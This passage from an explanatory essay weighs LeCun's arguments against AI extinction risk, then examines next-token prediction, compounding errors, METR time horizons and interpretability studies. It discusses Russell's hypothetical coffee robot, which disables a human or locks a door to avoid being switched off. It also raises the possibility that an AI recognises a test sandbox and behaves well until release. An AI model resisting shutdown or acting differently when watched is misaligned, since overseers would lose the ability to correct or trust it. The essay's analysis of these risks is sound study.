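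LeCun could reply that a simple idea may still take decades to turn into a working machine. That is possible, but it is an argument about engineering and does not depend on the comparison with a cat.

### Regulating jets in 1925

The claim that safety has to wait for a design rests mainly on LeCun's analogy with jet engines, which he used in several versions in 2023. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports a fuller version. LeCun said that jets would have sounded frightening in 1930, but careful engineering made them so reliable that hundreds of people can cross an ocean together safely.

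This argument is partly right. Engineers in 1925 could not have written a useful maintenance schedule for a jet engine, because they did not know which parts would wear out. A detailed safety standard for an AI system that nobody has designed could be equally useless, and it might lock in today's mistaken assumptions.

The history gives his argument less support. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937, so people had seven years to discuss a fairly definite design. Governments had begun to regulate aviation even earlier. A 1919 convention required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness, and under a 1926 law, US officials licensed pilots and inspected aircraft. None of these rules mentioned jets, but when jet airliners arrived in the 1950s, inspectors, licences and accident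 investigators were already in place.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean and tested a whole fuselage in a water tank until it burst, which showed that repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. What they learned made later airliners safer. People who fear extinction from AI argue that humanity might not survive the first AI accident to learn from it.

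LeCun answered that nobody would put passengers aboard an untested aircraft. In an interview with *TIME*, he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people building the first transatlantic jet, filling it with a thousand passengers and hoping that it would not explode. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. LeCun expected developers to test AI in "sandboxes", computer environments cut off from the outside world. Such testing is sensible for most machines, but a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an engine, might be able to tell that it is in a sandbox and behave well until it is released.

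LeCun objected to regulating research and development, but not to all regulation. He told the BBC that different uses of AI should have different rules, so that cars and medical scanners would not fall under the same law. If his analogy is read as a warning against restricting work on engines, the airworthiness rules of 1919 do not contradict it. Even then, it would not follow that governments should wait before hiring inspectors or learning how to test the most advanced models.

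### Whether there is time to prepare

Bengio did not claim to know when human-level AI would arrive, but he told The Hub that he would be worried even if it were 20 years away, because preparation takes so long. He gave climate change as an example of a problem on which governments had done too little for decades. Yudkowsky argued similarly in a March 2023 essay for *TIME* that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to GPT-4, and that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. If either of them is right, preparations could be late even if AI is not yet as clever as a cat.

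LeCun said that if people could not make such a machine safe, they would not build it. He mentioned nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous. They are a fair example of restraint, although nuclear cars were also heavy, expensive and unnecessary, so manufacturers lost little by abandoning them. Tegmark thought competition would make AI different. He said that researchers used to advise against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies had already done both.

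Meta's experience also weakens the off-switch argument. The company had offered its first Llama model only to selected researchers, but the whole model leaked online within weeks, as Kahn notes. A company can turn off a model that runs only in its own data centre, but nobody can turn off every copy once thousands of people have downloaded it. LeCun was arguing for more open release while relying on the off switch.

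LeCun also did not follow his own rule about waiting for a design. He told The Hub that he had given a lot of thought to safe AI and had found "a potential solution, which we haven't built", "so we don't know if it works." This is safety research on a future machine, and it is hard to see why it was useful for LeCun to do in 2023 but premature for everyone else.

In the same interview he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said that making them larger would not change this. He was not worried, because he did not believe larger ones would reach human-level intelligence and expected something better to replace them within five years. His reassurance therefore depended on those predictions. If language models kept improving and companies kept using them, his own description of them would be a reason for concern.

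### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Two of LeCun's arguments do not depend on the cat comparison. One is that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. He made this case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which argues that animals evolved a survival instinct and that machines did not.

In 2023 he told the Financial Times that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful, so the cleverest people evidently do not take over. He told The Hub that baboons and chimpanzees care about rank because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans don't. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a post in which he predicted that AI would surpass humans in every domain but that humans would still be in charge. His reason was that people would design AI to be like a brilliant employee with no ambition to run the company.

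The examples show that a clever being doesn't have to want power. They are weaker evidence of what happens between groups with very different abilities. Tegmark pointed out that humans have usually driven other species to extinction as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest for money. He also described how people could gradually lose control without any machine wanting anything. In this scenario, companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, the same happens with armies and governments, and eventually people no longer run the economy they depend on.

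Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had put a sharper objection to LeCun in their 2019 discussion, which is quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!* Russell imagined a simple simulated robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable the human. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

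Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the human switches the robot off is 1 in 100. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button first. A program that only maximises points will therefore press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, provided that doing so loses it no points. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Bengio gave the same reason for worry in 2023, when he called self-preservation a useful subgoal for almost any goal.

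LeCun had several answers, and the French newsletter Parlons Futur reproduces part of the exchange. He said the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. More importantly, he thought only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In the example, engineers could subtract 10 points for disabling a human. Pressing the button would then leave the robot with minus 9 points, so it would choose the option worth 0.99.

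This works in the example because there is only one harmful action and the designer knows what it is. A robot in a real house might lock the kitchen door to keep the human from reaching the switch, and it would face no penalty for that unless somebody had thought of it beforehand. LeCun replied that engineers could add new safeguards when they saw unexpected behaviour. They could, as long as the early mistakes were small and the machine did not prevent the correction.

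Russell's robot is far less intelligent than a cat, so his example does not depend on high intelligence. Greater intelligence would help a system find such strategies in the real world, where there is no labelled button in front of it.

### Designing safe goals

LeCun's other independent argument is that engineers can build safe goals into AI from the start. In 2023 he presented the planning system from his 2022 paper as "objective-driven AI". The system would score every plan it considered, and the scoring would always include guardrails, which are fixed penalties for harming people. He considered this safer than a language model, which has no separate component where engineers can set such limits.

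It is a more serious safety proposal than the comparison with a cat. But a machine that searches for the plan with the lowest cost also closely resembles Russell's coffee robot, more than the chatbots of 2023 did. Its safety would depend on whether the costs covered every important kind of harm and whether the world model predicted that harm correctly, because a guardrail against injuring people does nothing if the system fails to foresee the injury.

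LeCun compared the problem with making laws, telling the Financial Times that engineers could encode "moral character" in AI in the same way that laws govern people's behaviour. In an argument with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, he had said that corporations have more than human abilities and that societies already control them through corporate law. Yudkowsky answered that combining people does not add much brilliance. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together could outthink the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect, and mentioned a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players from around the world. Corporations are also made up of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime, so the methods that control them may not work on machines.

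A year later, after many debates with LeCun, Bengio returned to the question in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He holds that nobody yet knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine behave as its developers intend. Rosenblatt (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, identifies this as the post's central claim. In 2023 LeCun had a proposal but no working system to test it on, so he could not show that Bengio was wrong.

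### The Munk Debate

The two sides met in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it.

At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, initially reported that support fell to 61%, and a reader later added the organisers' final count of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3% swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

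They won under the rules, but the result is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. Nobody has reported how many people answered the email. If only a few hundred did, chance could easily account for three percentage points, and people with stronger opinions may have been more likely to reply. Almost two thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat.

The vote is even weaker evidence of the effect of comparing AI with animals, because that effect can't be separated from those of the dozens of other arguments the four speakers made. LeCun and Mitchell also made different cases. According to von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, Mitchell argued that AI would remain below human level for a long time. LeCun expected machines to surpass people and said that engineers would keep them under control. He put the risk of extinction at about that of an asteroid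 strike, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million. To measure how the cat comparison affects opinions, researchers would have to give two groups the same information, include the comparison for only one of them, and then ask both about AI risk.

### Commercial interests

LeCun accused the companies that sided with his opponents of acting from self-interest. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft supported proposals for governments to license the training of very large models. LeCun told the Financial Times that companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that protect the businesses they are supposed to restrain. Licensing could do this because large companies can afford lawyers and safety audits that small competitors can't.

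Andreessen made the charge with an analogy he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle, about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's version, sincere believers in AI doom are the Baptists, and company executives who want to keep out competitors are the bootleggers. Mitchell suggested another motive, saying that telling the world a product could destroy humanity is "great marketing" for its power.

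The charge of self-interest was partly plausible. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement while his company was selling access to GPT-4, and a licensing system could have protected its lead. The charge is weak against Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, and Bengio, a university professor with no language model to sell.

Meta had as much at stake as its rivals. It was behind them in selling AI products, and the White House had left it out of a meeting with companies at "the forefront of A.I. innovation", as Kahn reports. Giving Llama away helped Meta attract developers and made it harder for OpenAI to charge high prices. Licensing would have especially threatened this plan, because a company that has released a model cannot monitor its users or withdraw the model. Meta also limited its openness in ways that suited it. The licence for Llama 2 required any company with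 more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected few companies other than Meta's largest competitors.

So Meta had good reason to tell governments that its models were too stupid to be dangerous, while telling developers they were worth using. Fortune (2023) observed that Clegg had promoted AI largely by playing down both its risks and its abilities. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, which would also have had to pay for licences.

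Meta's plans for Llama do not fully explain LeCun's views. He published his argument about dominance in 2019, more than three years before the first Llama model, and he kept his position after leaving the company. In May 2026, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he still considered fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and blamed them for depression among some high school students. By then he had founded AMI Labs, whose investors were betting on his alternative to language models.

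## 2023 to 2026: Is a language model only autocomplete?

People who call a language model "only autocomplete" usually start from the true premise that it produces a likely next token, and conclude that it cannot understand or plan and so gives little cause for worry. Grzankowski writes that if everyone were convinced that these systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity.

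That conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. Sceptics have tried to support it by arguing that prediction needs only shallow rules, or that errors accumulate as a text gets longer. Both claims are more precise than the slogan, and researchers have since tested them.

### Anything that writes is a next-token predictor

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

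P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the earlier example, a network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If it then gives "the" 0.9 and "fish" 0.95, the probability that it continues with "all the fish" is 0.44 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.38.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every process that produces text. If a physicist sat the same exam a million times, with small chance differences each time, an observer could record how often each word followed each possible beginning. A program that drew its words from those records would write the physicist's answers, right and wrong, as often as the physicist does. In this formal sense, the physicist and a machine that types random letters are both next-token predictors, so being one does not limit how capable a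 system can be.

The chain rule does not guarantee that a particular network can compute the right probabilities. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) objected that language models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output". A network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question. If it has to answer "4,817 times 236" at once, it must do the whole multiplication within that fixed amount.

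The model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps. To multiply 4,817 by 236, it can first write that 4,817 × 200 is 963,400 and that 4,817 × 36 is 173,412, then add the two numbers. Each extra token gives it another round of computation and can store an intermediate result for later rounds to use. Models can also do more without such notes than they used to. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can complete with no written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

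### What accurate prediction takes

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known reply to the autocomplete charge in March 2023, in a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, in which the text breaks off on the last page just before the detective names the criminal. Sutskever argued that a system has to understand the book to predict the next word well. Hinton made the same point on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that October: "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

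The argument depends on what "really accurately" means. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and five suspects. A model with no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 0.2, and its training penalty at that word is about 1.6. A model that has solved the case has a penalty near zero. Averaged over the book, the difference is 0.000016 per token, so a network could predict novels very accurately without ever solving a mystery. It could also use shortcuts to predict the culprit's name. Grammar shows that a name comes next, and in many such books the culprit is someone the detective has not yet accused.

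So understanding may be necessary for perfect prediction, but no model predicts perfectly, and shallow rules can get many predictions right. Sutskever's supporters can answer that the training text contains billions of places where some general skill would help a little. A network has too few parameters to store a separate trick for each, so training may eventually favour a method that works in all of them. That is a guess about what training produces, and the example of the novel can't show whether it is right.

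Language models are still getting much better at predicting the next token, and small improvements in average prediction can reflect large improvements in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, each tested, after pretraining, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The average prediction penalty, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from then on, about seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

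### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun's own case against next-token prediction is more mathematical. In March 2023 he argued at a New York University debate that autoregressive language models are "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, then *n* tokens are all right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

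| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

For any fixed error rate *e*, the chance of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. In posts after the debate, reproduced in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make *e* smaller but said that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". The Harvard slides call it "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, he was still telling a seminar in September 2025 that such models "are doomed".

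The table also supports a reply to the argument, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model write about ten times as much with the same chance of success. A model with a 1% error rate has an even chance of making no errors over 69 tokens, and one with a 0.1% rate has the same chance over 693. The formula limits how much a particular model can be expected to write correctly, but it doesn't show how low *e* can go, and a user who needs 10,000 correct tokens doesn't need the model to stay correct for a billion.

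The formula also depends on what counts as an error. Most sentences have many acceptable continuations, and a programmer can solve the same problem with hundreds of different programs. A model that writes "the" where the original author wrote "all" has not made a mistake. The relevant *e* is the chance that a token rules out every good ending, which may be far smaller than the chance of an imperfect word.

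Critics have mostly questioned the assumption that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption when he explained the argument to Fridman in 2024. Fridman asked whether a model might instead drift back towards the truth. Dependence between errors can matter a great deal. If 100 answers of 100 tokens each included two with 50 errors each and 98 with none, the average error rate would be 1% per token, as in the first row of the table. But 98% of the answers would be right, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

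LeCun can repair this part of the argument. If *e* is the chance of an error at a given token when everything before it is right, the chain rule gives the probability of a perfect text exactly, as a product of terms (1 − *e*), without assuming that errors are independent. He must still assume that the error rate stays above some minimum as the text grows. If instead the rate starts at 1% and each token's rate is 99% of the previous token's, the chance of a perfect text stays at or above about 37%, however long the text is.

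Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) think something like this happens. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, they cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. At these tokens, a model commits to a fact or a logical step, while grammar and the surrounding words nearly determine the rest. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 such key tokens, and the model has a 1% error rate at each and makes no errors elsewhere, the chance of success is 40%, compared with 0.004% in the table.

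This merely postpones the problem if a text ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens, since the chance then falls to about 0.01%. Arbuzov and his co-authors suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and may stop growing. They call their model a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured all its quantities together on one set of tasks.

LeCun's argument is weakest on correction. He pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers on a small part of it, and argues that a model that leaves that part can't return because it can't delete what it has written. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, likewise says that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. But a model can correct an error without deleting it. It can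 write that the last step was wrong and redo it, and an agent can run its program and read the error message. If a model makes an otherwise fatal error in 1% of its steps but catches nine out of ten of those errors in time, its effective error rate is 0.1%, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second.

### When errors do build up

There is good evidence that the problem LeCun described is real. During pretraining a network reads text written by people, but when it generates text it reads its own output, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured its effect in text from GPT-2-era models and found that excess errors grew with the length of the text. The paper suggests that this may be why such models often repeated themselves.

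*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two models often got the last digit of a long multiplication wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. A calculating procedure would not need that help, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For 4,817 × 236 it must be 2, because 7 × 6 is 42. The paper suggests that a model may detect that its answer so far is wrong and then continue with more mistakes, since in human writing one mistake often follows another.

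In some tasks, errors build up even faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on simple repetitive jobs with one correct output. Accuracy held up at first, then dropped steeply, typically after 10 to 300 items, although the models could take in far longer texts. Such jobs suit LeCun's argument unusually well, because a single wrong token makes the output wrong and nothing in the output shows that an item is missing. A user could avoid the problem by asking the model to write a short program instead.

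### From tokens to hours of work

The useful measure of an agent is how much work it can do before it fails. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs agents on the same tasks. It plots each agent's success rate against the human times and finds the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

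*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's early results roughly fitted LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent with a horizon of *h* minutes then completes a task of *t* minutes with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*), the same formula as for radioactive decay with a half-life of *h*. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, at 59 minutes. By Ord's formula, it should complete a two-hour task about a quarter of the time. It should reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 19 minutes (METR measured 15) and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

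Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step ruins the whole task, and that the agents of 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

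In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. It calculated the chance of success as 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and a smaller *k* means it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time if *k* is 0.6, but only 0.1% of the time if *k* is 1.

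A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any agent becoming more reliable as it works, so this is weaker evidence against compounding errors than it looks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 160 minutes on the rest, with a constant failure rate in each group. It will complete 73% of ten-minute tasks and 25% of 160-minute ones. Someone who assumed that all tasks were alike would extrapolate from the first figure to less than 1% at 160 minutes, then see the 25% and conclude that the failure rate had fallen. Nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

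Zhao's way around this difficulty is to run the same agent on the same task twice. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls as work goes on, the two short runs are harder because the agent must get through the risky opening twice. In METR's older data, five leading models did better on the repeated runs than would be expected with a constant or falling rate, which suggests that the rate rises. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also warns that the result assumes a long task behaves like a longer stretch of a short one, which cannot be tested with any horizon data. Researchers therefore do not yet know whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

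METR (2026) found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Ord's original formula can convert these horizons into an error rate like LeCun's *e*.

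| Model | Time horizon | Failure rate per human-minute, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 0.24% |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 0.04% |

The conversion is rough, because METR changed its tasks and the error rate may not be constant. Even so, the effective error rate fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level in under two years, in systems that still write one token at a time. LeCun was right that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but he gave no good reason to think this would stop them from handling long tasks.

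The horizons are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

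METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, while ordinary work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons inside the two companies. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

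### What researchers found inside networks

Success on a task can't show whether a model understands it or relies on many shortcuts, so researchers have looked at the numbers inside networks as they run. One of the first clear results came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. Whether a move is legal depends on the colour of discs all over the board, and any turn can change many of them.

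In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5" and "D6", with no description of the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had simply memorised games, the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested the model on such games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which showed that it hadn't.

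They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when they used an untrained network. Since the first network might contain this information without using it, the team changed its activity to match a board with one disc flipped. The network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was computing the state of the board and using it to predict moves. The intervention worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

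Later work made this result simpler and less impressive. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the network records each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, in a form that a simple probe can read. In 2024, a group of independent researchers studied how the network works out the colours and found many narrow rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves and squares. The network does have a model of the board, but it seems to build it from these special cases.

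A patchwork can fail badly outside familiar conditions. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One model gave legal turns almost every time and found good routes, as if it had learned the street map. But the map implied by its directions included nonexistent streets that would have had to pass over other roads. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between bodies, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity in place of Newton's, and that law changed from one set of systems to another.

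These were small models trained on one kind of data. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant. They built a stand-in for parts of the network from millions of simpler components, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *it*". They traced which components contributed to an answer, then tested the explanation by turning components up or down in the original model.

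In one experiment, researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as an ordinary autocomplete program would. When they suppressed the components for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted components for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The planned word was therefore shaping the words before it.

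A system that produces one token at a time can still carry a plan from one step to the next. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, describes the network as a function with no hidden state of mind, in which any strategy vanishes after each step. But the words already written don't change, so the network computes the same internal values for them at every later step and can use those values to choose the next word. A plan formed at the line break is therefore still available six words later.

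The study also tested whether the model was recalling memorized answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated components representing Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped those components for ones representing California, it answered "Sacramento". A memorized sentence about Dallas would not have changed in that way, so the model was combining two facts: that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

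Its arithmetic, however, again combines partial methods. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of components to estimate that the answer was in the low nineties and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had similarly found that groups of neurons in several open models respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range.

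The experiments rule out the idea that models only retrieve stored text, and show planning over at least a line of verse. They also show that a correct answer can come from rules of thumb that may break under slightly different conditions. Neither side of the old argument predicted this mixture. Lindsey and his colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so most of what happens even in the model they studied is still unexplained.

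### What training rewards

These questions all concern what a network learns by predicting, but developers now do much of their training with a different goal. Suppose 30% of people who write about a tricky question give the right answer and 70% give a popular wrong one. The best possible predictor of human text gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, and its average penalty is 0.61. Raising that probability to 0.99 would increase the penalty to 3.2, because 70% of people write the wrong answer.

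Reinforcement learning rewards answers for their score, whether or not people would have written them. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, raising the probability of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.99 raises the average score by the same amount. This change makes the network a worse predictor of human text but better at the new task, so "predicts what people would write" no longer describes the goal of training. Developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained network, which is one reason the results still read like human prose.

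In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the kind of correction that LeCun's formula leaves out. It trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained network by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers in a set format, but the model also learned to write longer working and to stop and recheck its steps. Over the same training, its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

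Researchers dispute how much of this is new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that pretrained networks could match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both had a few hundred attempts at each problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly made the networks more likely to reach a good solution on the first attempt. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer and found problems it could solve that the original network could not solve in any number of attempts. Reinforcement learning has a large practical effect in either case, since users rarely want to search through hundreds of answers for the right one.

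Training on results works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks which are harder to check may not have seen the same gain. METR's failed test designs fit this pattern. The shift from imitating human writing to training on results also matters for the argument about risk, because the new training favours whatever earns the reward, including methods that the developers did not intend. Russell's coffee robot was an example of that problem, so the example is harder to dismiss when a system has been trained this way.

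### The philosophers' dispute over "just"

Grzankowski and his co-authors, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, argue that this change of training has given language models a new function. Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children started to play with it and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has not reworked the basic product for that purpose, so the three philosophers still consider it a water displacer. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers train the models further to answer questions and give advice.

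This is a reasonable way to decide what a model is for, but it has little to do with what the model can do. WD-40 loosens a rusty bolt however philosophers define its function, and a network could be dangerous or useful even if it were officially only a next-token predictor.

Their other argument is that token prediction doesn't explain the differences between models. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg. They compare the view that models "just" predict tokens with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Genes do build organisms, but biologists still need to study how whole organisms survive. Anyone who insists on the lowest level of description also has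 to say why they stop at tokens, when the network could equally be called a number cruncher.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the sceptics' arguments more systematically. Two of its four authors work at Google, which sells language models. The paper points out that explaining a model's output as prediction counts against explaining it as reasoning only if the two explanations conflict, and often they don't. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic problem. A network might fail to learn logic from such sentences, but its being trained on prediction is no reason to expect that.

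The explanations do compete in some cases. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain and joy, so a model trained on it will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Prediction fully explains them, and the paper accepts that this undermines a chatbot's claim to be conscious. It defends only the modest view that it can be right to credit a model with knowledge or beliefs, and it calls for much more caution about consciousness.

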